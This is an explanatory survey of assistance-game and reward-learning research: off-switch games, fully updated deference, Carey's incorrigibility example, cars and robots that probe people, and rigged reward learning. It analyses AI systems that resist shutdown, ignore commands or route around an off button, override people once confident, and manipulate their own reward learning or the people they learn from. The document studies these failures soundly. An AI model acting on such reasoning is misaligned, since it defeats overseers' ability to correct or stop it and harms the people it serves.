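AssistanceZero trains its assistant against a fixed model of the person, but real people also learn how to work with an assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which both sides learn. In each round, the person has a goal, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The person's action affects the reward directly and also signals what the assistant should do, so the two have to develop a shared code while they work.

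Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. If the person could want any of ten things and each player has five actions, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion, possible pairs. The researchers give efficient algorithms for both players that together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair would earn, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4) over T rounds. If the players start with a shared codebook that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T. After a million rounds, ignoring multipliers, the shortfall would be about 32,000 without the codebook and 1,000 with it. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

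The shortfall stays small only if the person rarely changes the code and the assistant adapts quickly when they do. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, but the person has to follow a prescribed one, which real people are unlikely to do. Unlike the coffee robot, the assistant also sees the reward after every round.

In some games, a person and a robot can reach an understanding in a single step. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a game in which they build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, the person adds a third, and the robot adds the last. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

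Suppose the robot starts out 80 per cent sure that the person wants the tall shape, but the person wants the wide one and puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people act as though they were alone, it expects someone who wants the wide shape to do this every time and someone who wants the tall shape to do it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape therefore rises only from 20 to 33 per cent, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side and completed the same wrong shape. A person who chose more carefully would do no better, because both placements are equally good ways to start the tall shape. The person can't get the wide shape if the robot's initial belief in it is below one third.

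Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that people anticipate how it will interpret their actions. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put their block on top, since a block at the side might suggest the wide one. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean "wide", and it completes the right shape whatever it believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of mutual reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever every goal has its own signal and giving the signal has no downside for the person. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. They tested the method only in simulations of this building task.

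They also argue that such a robot gives people more control even when its model of them is inaccurate. That may be true for someone who learns how the robot interprets them, but it can go badly for someone who doesn't. If people who want the tall shape choose between the two starting moves at random, half their attempts will end in the wide shape. When 80 per cent of people want the tall shape, the robot that reads signals into their actions would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the robot that doesn't, which always builds the tall shape.

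Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes the same danger in a game where the person doesn't yet know which of several slot machines pays best and the robot plays them on the person's behalf. If the two agree on a code, the person's choices can serve purely as messages and they can learn as well as possible, but if they use different codes, they can do arbitrarily badly.

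### The off-switch game

Someone who can't get a robot to understand them may still want to switch it off. A robot that maximises a fixed reward function has a reason to prevent this, because it can't pursue its goal while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the reward can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off.

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without consulting the person, which is worth E[U], the average of U under its belief. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait. A person who never makes mistakes will let the robot go ahead if U is positive and switch it off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

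Waiting for the person's decision can't have a lower expected value than either alternative. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, because the person's decision gives the robot free information about whether U is positive. If the switch were equally likely to go off whatever the value of U, as it might be if lightning triggered it, the robot would learn nothing about U and would have no reason to wait.

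Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is what the person wants and −20 if it isn't, like clearing the papers off the desk:

| Robot's confidence that the action is wanted | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 |

Deferring to a person who never errs gains the robot 6 when it is 70 per cent confident, but only 0.2 when it is 99 per cent confident. If the person decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, the robot does better, by its own estimate, to override them once it is more than about 97.4 per cent sure. That estimate depends on the robot's confidence, which may be misplaced, as it was when the tidying robot started with the wrong prior.

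Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. The first part is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is good at telling good actions from bad ones. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. When a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, the second part is likely to be larger, and the researchers think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

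A designer could make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what correct Bayesian updating would give. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The argument for deference therefore depends on the robot estimating its own uncertainty accurately.

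### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn about U from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into an objection to the whole approach. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as MIRI's response to CHAI. MIRI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organisation, and CHAI is the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL and off-switch papers.

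Suppose an AI has narrowed what people want to two reward hypotheses and considers them equally likely. The best compromise it can find scores 40 under either one. If it shuts down, people will carry on without it and score 60 under whichever hypothesis is true, because they know what they want. Between these options, it should shut down, even if it is far more capable than they are. But suppose it can also avoid being shut down, watch people until it knows which hypothesis is true, and then score 90. It should then resist shutdown, because its uncertainty is now a reason to stay on and learn rather than to defer.

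It doesn't help to make the AI believe that it can't find out which hypothesis is true. The AI had a reason to defer only because it expected people's behaviour to depend on what they really want, and if it does, the AI can learn by observing them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the AI has no reason to think they would do better without it. An AI that can't reduce its uncertainty will maximise the average of the remaining hypotheses, as though that average were a fixed reward function.

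Defenders of assistance games reply that resisting shutdown isn't necessarily a failure. If the AI's hypotheses include the true reward function and it learns correctly, it is right when it concludes that shutting it down would leave people worse off. Arbital accepts that an AI guaranteed to learn the true values would need no off switch. But it argues that nobody knows how to specify a prior and a learning method that would reliably lead to those values, and that the switch is meant for cases where the designers got this wrong.

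Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. It would welcome correction about the colour, but no protest could persuade it to stop making paperclips, because people want them under every hypothesis it considers.

Another reply is that an AI may remain uncertain for a long time, which would give researchers time to improve its model of what people want. Arbital answers that a sufficiently capable AI could foresee what it would eventually conclude and act on that now. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty about the reward matters only while there is still something to learn. The commenter doesn't find fully updated deference a compelling objection, but rejects the approach for other reasons.

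The dispute is therefore mostly about whether designers can write down a set of hypotheses that includes the true one. If they can, an AI has little need to defer once it has finished learning, but if they can't, its deference can fail well before then.

### When the hypotheses leave out the truth

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this failure can happen in a small game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and can tell the robot what to do. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

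A faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, because it expects that action to yield either 2 or 54. It can update its belief about θ perfectly and still ignore the person, because nothing it learns about θ would change its decision. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. Even if everything goes as well as possible the rest of the time, the average result is −1.05, so the person would be better off without the robot.

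Letting the person command a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the command as more evidence about θ and carries on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the robot's belief is correct, and the sign error makes that belief wrong in a way that evidence can't fix.

Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown commands. The person can now order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a way around the states where the shutdown command works, it does so, and the average is negative again.

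Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down creates a different problem, because a working robot then shuts down too and does nothing useful. Carey also tries giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The faulty robot then shuts down if avoiding the button would reduce its reward. But if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts, the faulty robot avoids it.

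Testing might catch a sign error in the reward function, but an omission may be harder to notice. Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes however many orders it observes. Such a robot can't simply obey every order either, because then it could never improve on the person's own decisions.

One proposed safeguard has the robot follow orders for a fixed number of steps and then check how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the model is probably wrong. Carey objects that this check catches only some kinds of error, and that the robot will still resist correction when it has the others. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify than on the whole prior and reward function being right. Defenders of assistance games can fairly reply that programming errors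 threaten any design. Even the verified module protected the person in Carey's game only as long as the robot couldn't find a way around the button.

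## Learning from people's reactions to the agent's own actions

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and waits for permission. It could instead begin the action and watch how people react, as drivers often do. Someone who wants to change lanes may drift towards the next lane to see whether the driver there makes room.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, programmed a simulated self-driving car to learn about a nearby driver from how the driver reacts to its movements. The car has to infer whether the driver is paying attention, because it can't observe this directly. If both cars keep driving as they were, an attentive driver and a distracted one may behave the same way. If the car moves partway into the driver's lane, an attentive driver reacts and a distracted one may not.

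The car infers the driver's state of attention rather than what the driver wants, but the method treats both as hidden variables that affect behaviour. It represents each state by a reward function, and the one for a distracted driver gives less weight to avoiding collisions. This may predict behaviour well enough, but someone looking at a phone wants to avoid crashing as much as anyone else does. A robot that used the same method to learn what people want could conclude that they don't care about something they just hadn't noticed.

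### How the car chooses a probe

The car plans a few moves ahead and replans at every step:

1. For each hypothesis about the driver, it predicts how the driver would respond to a possible sequence of moves. It assumes that the driver knows these moves in advance and responds in the way that earns them the most reward.
2. It works out what it would believe after seeing each response.
3. It chooses the moves with the best combination of information and progress.
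4. It acts, observes the driver's real response and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with a version of the Boltzmann rule as its choice model.

At each step, the car's reward is

H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ·(task reward)

where H is entropy and the task reward covers things like avoiding collisions. The researchers set λ by trial and error.

Suppose the car initially considers the driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that an attentive driver would brake 90 per cent of the time when nudged and a distracted driver 10 per cent of the time. The first nudge then yields 0.53 bits of information on average. If a nudge reduces the task reward by 0.3 and λ is 1, the car should nudge. If the driver brakes, a second nudge would yield only 0.21 bits on average, so the car should stop probing. If λ were 2, even the first nudge wouldn't be worthwhile.

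Exact planning is intractable here, so Sadigh and colleagues give the car a bonus for information itself, which a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't get. The bonus can lead the car to seek information it has no use for, as the robot that asked about pears did. In one test, the car brakes in front of a driver just to find out whether the driver is paying attention.

### What drivers did

The researchers tested three probes:

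| The car's probe | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | What the car did when the driver was distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges into the driver's lane on a highway | Slows down or speeds up to avoid it | May keep the same speed and get closer | Moved back to its own lane |
| Brakes in front of the driver | Slows down and keeps a safe distance | Struggles to keep a safe distance | Braked less |
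| Inches into an intersection | Slows down | Doesn't slow down | Stopped, and even backed up |

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove with a car that probed and with one that only watched. With each car, they drove both while paying attention to the road and while playing a game on a phone. The measure was the probability the car assigned to the driver being attentive during each drive.

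Across both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Compared with watching, probing raised this probability for attentive drivers and lowered it for distracted ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers show their size only as curves over time. The car also considered only two hypotheses, and participants were instructed to match one or the other. Real drivers can be half attentive, or attentive but unwilling to give way.

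Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, adds that the car's ordinary reward function for safety and progress did not always keep it from coming dangerously close to the human driver or even colliding with them.

Sadigh and colleagues list other limitations. They assume that the driver's state stays the same throughout, but probing might make a defensive driver aggressive. It could also startle a distracted driver into paying attention, and the car would then be estimating a state it had just changed. They didn't test whether people would accept being probed, and they note that people might not always react well.

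### From finding out to influencing

A car that can predict how drivers will respond to its actions can choose actions that lead to a particular response. In Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), which extends the earlier work, the car gets drivers to change lanes or to go first through an intersection. It sometimes reverses to get the other driver to go first. The car's planning produced these signals without anyone programming them by hand.

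*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes an agent that first probes a person's behaviour and then influences it. In the paper's simulation, a driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second is following a self-driving car that starts at 20. If the car only watches, it can't tell that the driver wants to go faster, because it is blocking the way. After 50 seconds, a car that only watched estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86 metres per second, while one that alternated between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing estimated it at 23.56.

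The probing car chooses the actions it expects to change its belief about the driver the most. If it concludes that the driver wants to go faster than 23 metres per second, it slows down next to a gap in the other lane, blocking the driver until they change lanes. The researchers intend this to give fast drivers a clearer road. But the driver first has to put up with the probing and blocking, and has no say in whether the result is worth it.

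*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) combines the two aims in one calculation. The car's objective includes both the expected remaining entropy and a measure of how far the car's motion is from a target that its designers set in advance to encourage cooperative behaviour. The researchers say the resulting actions "gently steer human decisions toward safer outcomes". A separate constraint limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. The researchers say this keeps probing within people's tolerance for risk, but the designers, not the people, choose the limit.

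Other recent work uses dual control, a term from control engineering for choosing actions that both make progress and reduce uncertainty. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies it to joining a highway. In a simulation from *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car on a slip road speeds up 0.8 seconds into the encounter to test whether the other driver will yield. This takes the car off its planned motion, but the expected later benefit of knowing the answer outweighs that departure. The probing is therefore closer to acting on the value of information than to collecting a bonus for every bit of information.

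In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) ask when a car should stop probing. They define clarity as 1/(1 + the variance of the car's estimate of the driver's character), and penalise the car for low clarity. Halving the variance from 1 to 0.5 raises clarity by 0.17, but halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises clarity by only 0.08, so the car has less reason to probe as it learns. The car also keeps a larger safety margin while it is uncertain.

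The team ran 500 simulated lane merges with each method:

| Method | Successful merges | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| The new method | 94.6% | 1.2% |
| Best alternative | 92.6% | 1.4% |
| The team's version of the 2018 probing method | 86.6% | 3.0% |

The new method had six collisions and the best alternative had seven, so these results don't show that the new method is safer. In a separate comparison, a simpler version of the controller, with fixed safety margins and no incentive to probe, had a lower collision rate than the full version (0.5 per cent against 0.9) but took longer per run (7.9 seconds on average against 5.6) and succeeded less often.

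Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the car will sacrifice for information at each step. Apart from errors in solving the planning problem, the sacrifice is at most the weight on the clarity penalty times (1 − clarity). This limit covers only the car's own objective, so a probe could satisfy it and still make the other driver brake hard. The results measure collisions and safety margins, but not other effects on that driver, such as lost time. The tests also involved only one other driver at a time, whose character the method assumes is stable.

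The assumption of a stable character is harder to defend when the agent can talk. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of an automated car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may show that the driver understands the situation, or only that they did as the car asked. Feng considers it an open problem how to distinguish behaviour that reveals a person's state from behaviour that the car's prompt produced.

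### Probing a crowd

Robots can also probe pedestrians. In Ji, Pan and colleagues' *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025), a robot moves through a crowd and estimates each person's personality from how they avoid it. Its objective adds up the information gain from everyone it can see, so it heads for the people whose personality estimates are most uncertain.

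In simulations, probing reduced errors in the personality estimates by an average of 29.2 per cent and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9 per cent, compared with a robot that only watched. With only one simulated person in a square room, the probing robot had 791 close encounters and the watching robot had 26. The probing robot never collided with anyone, but a real person might well feel that it was following them around.

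Ji and colleagues then had 20 people steer a dot through a simulated crowd for 160 seconds, without telling them that a robot might be present. The robot's estimates correlated moderately (0.47) with the results of a personality questionnaire. It sorted 70 per cent of people correctly into two broad types. Putting everyone in the more common type would have been right for 55 per cent.

To keep people comfortable, Ji and colleagues made the robot seek interaction less. Afterwards, 16 of the 20 participants said that no other dot had behaved unacceptably. The researchers take this as proof that the method maintains comfort, but the other four participants objected to something. The study didn't include a robot that didn't probe for comparison, so we can't tell whether they objected to the probing. A dot that gets too close on a screen is also much easier to tolerate than a machine that does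 so in a corridor.

The team also tried the method in a computer game with autistic participants and suggests that it could eventually help with diagnosis. The person probed might then benefit from the information, whereas a passer-by has less to gain from a robot estimating their personality.

### Picking up the papers

The office robot from earlier can probe too. It is 70 per cent sure that the papers on the desk are rubbish, and asking the owner is worth 3.06 before subtracting any penalty for asking. When the owner is back at the desk, the robot can start removing the papers slowly and put them back if the owner protests.

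The owner can see exactly which papers the robot is holding, so there is no risk that they are thinking of a different pile. Suppose their reaction is therefore right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an answer to a question. The robot finishes clearing the papers if it hears no protest and tidies around them if it does. Its average score is

0.7 × (0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 4) + 0.3 × (0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 20) = 7.97

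This is 3.97 better than tidying around the papers without finding out, so a robot that considers only its task score will probe instead of asking.

But the owner looks up and sees a machine carrying off their papers. Suppose the alarm reduces the owner's utility by 2.5 on average, perhaps because the reduction is a little over 8 when the papers matter and zero when they don't. Answering a question reduces it by 0.5.

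| | Asking | Starting to remove the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 3.06 | 3.97 |
| Cost to the owner | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Value after that cost | 2.56 | 1.47 |

When the burden on the owner is included, asking is better than the probe by 1.09. The probe would be better only if the burden from the alarm were less than about 1.41.

A robot that leaves these harms out of its score chooses the wrong method every time it faces this decision, and its preference for probing grows as it gets better at reading reactions. The score doesn't show the mistake, because probing does produce better information. The owner's distress even improves that information, since a loud protest is easier to interpret than a mild one.

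The 98 per cent figure also depends on the owner watching. Suppose they spend half the time looking at their phone and miss what the robot does then. The robot takes their silence as permission, so it throws away the papers in 51 per cent of the cases where the owner wants them. The true value of the probe falls to 0.49, but the robot still expects 3.97. A nudging car interprets a lack of reaction as distraction, and the office robot needs to consider that possibility too.

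The owner at least gets a tidier desk. In an assistance game, the robot will also take the alarm into account if the shared reward function includes it. A self-driving car shares no reward function with the driver in the next lane. The car's passenger gets a quicker merge, while the other driver has to brake and gets little in return, except perhaps a lower risk of a crash if the car learns that the driver is distracted.

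### Making the car count other people's costs

Anca Dragan, one of the researchers behind the 2016 study, was also part of a team that soon took up the problem of inconsiderate cars. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe that cars become more aggressive as they get better at predicting people. Such cars cut in front of drivers or inch forward at intersections to go first. The researchers call a car that considers only its own safety and driving quality "selfish", and propose this objective instead:

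car's total cost = its own cost + λc × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in a comparison case)

The weight λc sets how heavily the car's objective penalizes inconveniencing the driver. In simulations, raising it made the car leave a larger gap when it merged, so that the driver braked less. When the driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead of in front. At an intersection, it waited for the driver to pass before turning left.

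The comparison case can be a road without the car, a car that does everything it can to help the driver, or a car that keeps doing what it was already doing. The choice matters when the driver wants to turn right and the car is coming from their left. Compared with either of the first two cases, going first inconveniences the driver, so the car slows down. Compared with the third, it doesn't, because the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car goes first. The third case would be a poor fit for probing, because a car already creeping into an intersection could keep creeping without penalty.

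The researchers also found that adding courtesy to a model of human driving brought its predictions closer to recorded highway traffic. This suggests that drivers already give some weight to the trouble they cause each other, so a self-driving car designed without courtesy would drive less considerately than the people around it.

The size of λc matters as much as including the term. If the office robot counted the owner's costs at less than about 46 per cent of their true size, it would still pick up the papers instead of asking. Sun and colleagues also assume that the car already knows the driver's cost function, but a car probes because it doesn't know what kind of driver it is dealing with. It would have to estimate the cost of a probe for each possible kind of driver and average the estimates, because a nudge that makes an attentive driver brake might endanger a distracted one.

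An informative probe can also help the person being probed. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the car is trying to infer whether the driver beside it intends to merge. It slows down and shifts away to make room, and a driver who wants to merge begins to move over. The driver completes the merge sooner than with a car that only watches, even though the car's reward function doesn't reward helping. Adding a courtesy term to that function would give the car a reason to prefer a probe like this to one that forces the driver to brake, as long as it revealed enough.

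## When the agent can steer what it learns

A person's reaction to a probe depends on what the person wants, but it can also depend on how the agent probes. *Rigged reward learning* describes a household robot with a switch that lets a person choose whether it should cook or tidy. Cooking earns the robot more reward than tidying, so the robot has a reason to set the switch to "cook" itself or to manipulate the person into doing so.

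*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a less obvious case (wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward). A bot earns reward for letting users into the private part of a forum if they have a right to be there, and it checks this by asking for a password. The bot can tell a user the password before asking for it. The user then answers correctly, but the bot has learned nothing about whether the user has a right to be there.

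Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when an agent can do this. Their agent learns its reward function while acting on it, and its score comes from whichever reward function it ends up with:

value of policy π = Σ P(h | π) · [Σ P(R | h)·R(h)]

Here h is a complete history of what the agent did and observed. The learning process is the rule P(R | h), which gives each reward function R a probability after any history. The agent's actions affect h, so they affect both how well it does, R(h), and which reward function is used to measure that. A Bayes-optimal planner also chooses actions that change its belief, but Bayes' rule limits how that belief can change, whereas the learning process here can be any rule.

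### Asking a parent

In the paper's main example, a child will adopt the career recommended by the first parent they ask. The reward function for becoming a banker is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the one for becoming a doctor yields 1. Whether asking a parent counts as learning depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to favour either career. The right career is then a fact about the family, and asking either parent reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be some way of assigning reward functions to possible worlds μ such that, after every history,

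P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h)

The world determines the reward function, and the agent's history only helps it work out which world it is in.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". There is nothing left to find out, and the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. This makes the process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's expected conclusion,

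Σ P(h | π)·[Σ P(R | h)·R]

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. The inner sum is a weighted average of the reward functions themselves. For this child, it is the banker's reward function after asking the mother and the doctor's after asking the father, so the condition fails.

In the third case, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", whatever the other would say. The child has an even chance of becoming a banker whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable, but it is still influenceable. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that it is the right career, so it would have to be right in every world where she would give that answer. Likewise, "doctor" would have to be right in every world where the father would say it. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", both can't be right,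 so no fact about the world determines the right career.

The child follows the same rule in all three cases, so a designer can't tell from the rule alone whether a learning process is riggable. The designer also needs to know what the agent believes about the people it will ask.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, explains unriggability as conservation of expected evidence. This is why the office robot's two possible beliefs after asking about the papers averaged out at 0.7, the same as its belief before asking. The post gives the example of an AI whose reward function depends on whether a coin shows heads or tails. If the AI doesn't look at the coin, its belief stays at 50:50. If it looks, it becomes certain, but it is equally likely to see either side, so its belief is still 50:50 on average. If it can turn the coin to heads, its average belief shifts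 towards heads, and the AI is choosing its reward function instead of learning it.

### Reversing the lesson

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward function rewards it for winning with that colour. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it plays. Each reward function remains equally likely whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping them, because it can then earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

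Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. Take the case where the parents answer independently. Under the matching uninfluenceable process, if both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is half the banker's plus half the doctor's. After the mother says "banker", these two possibilities average to exactly the banker's reward function, as required, but nobody in the family wants either mixture. The theorem shows that the child acts as if it were learning facts about some reward function, but not that this reward function is what the parents want.

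### Losing by every standard

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child again knows what each parent will say, but asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score as a banker | 9 | 10 |
| Score as a doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both rows. But a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and scores 9, while one who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1. So the child asks the mother and accepts the penalty.

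In a more disturbing version, from a commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an agent can give someone heroin or ask whether they want to try it. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by either standard. But the agent knows what it will conclude after each action, so it compares the 5 for giving heroin with the 1 for asking, and gives the heroin.

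Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice when it follows its best policy. In effect, it judges all its policies by the same average reward function, so a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every reward function can't score highest. For any riggable process, some replacement of the reward functions makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty, even though the learning rule keeps the same structure. Whether a riggable agent harms itself in this way therefore depends on which reward functions it is learning about.

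### Three mistakes in a gridworld

The researchers then trained agents in a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of the starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's. Every step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Until the agent asks a parent, its learning process gives each reward function a probability of one half.

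The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, with a counterfactual agent, which tries to satisfy whatever answer the mother would give. Both learned by Q-learning, a common method that estimates from experience how much reward each action will lead to.

| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
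|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either parent could say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but could say either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

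In the first row, the standard agent makes a five-step trip to ask the mother a question, though it already knows she will say "banker". Its learning process counts only answers it has heard, so the money is worth 5 to the agent before she speaks and 10, its full value to a banker, afterwards. Good's theorem about free information assumes that making an observation doesn't affect how well the available actions succeed, but here hearing the answer doubles the score for picking up the money.

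The agent's refusal to ask in the second row violates the same assumption in the opposite direction. Hearing "doctor" would reduce the value of the money from 5 to nothing, so the agent avoids both parents. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to everything it knew would make neither mistake, because hearing an answer it was already certain of would not change its beliefs.

*Learning and manipulating learning* describes how a confidence threshold can produce a similar refusal. An AI must ask two guards, one of whom always lies, whether people prefer cake or death. Once it is 99 per cent sure which guard is truthful, it must accept that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98 per cent sure, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. It then does better to stop investigating, or to force the guard to say "death" before it becomes any surer.

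In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer and it expects the same mix of answers from either parent. Bayesian updating is the assumption of Good's theorem that fails here. The father's answer reveals nothing about the mother's, so a Bayesian agent that wanted to satisfy her would still be at 50:50 after hearing it, but the standard agent becomes certain. Ignoring both parents and taking the money would have earned it an average of 4.9 by the mother's standard. Asking the father halves that to 2.45, and the extra steps account for only 0.2 of the loss.

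These problems are tiny and artificial, and the learning process was flawed from the start. But the agents learned to avoid questions and choose convenient informants through ordinary training for reward, without being programmed to do either.

### Asking what people would have said

The counterfactual agent avoids these mistakes by learning about an imaginary history. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reward function written on a note in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change that function. If it is told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. But if it is told to maximise the function the envelope would have contained if nobody had turned the agent on, writing a note doesn't help, because the agent's note isn't evidence of what people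 would otherwise have written.

The same repair works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines the right reward function in each possible world as whatever the agent would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ)·P(R | h)

The agent can still explore, but only to find out which world it is in. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk to the mother, which is why her answer counted as correct. If the researchers had made walking to the father the default, the agent that asked him in the third row would have been right. Under the repair, someone other than the agent still has to choose the informant.

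The repair also limits what people can change later. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers of an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

In the earlier flight-booking example, Alice added a penalty for layovers only after she saw the program choose a flight with one. If the program had instead maximised the reward function she would have written had it never been switched on, it would have kept booking flights with layovers. People often find out what they want by seeing a machine get it wrong, so the reward function they would have written without the machine can miss preferences they discover this way.

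*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) had already identified this problem. It describes a robot at a concert that is meant to give wristbands only to people old enough to drink, and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot earns reward for serving drinks, so it gives everyone a wristband. A human checks one attendee in a hundred at random, too few to stop it. One fix is to reward the robot for serving people who would have had wristbands if it had always checked ID. The robot then serves only people it believes are old enough.

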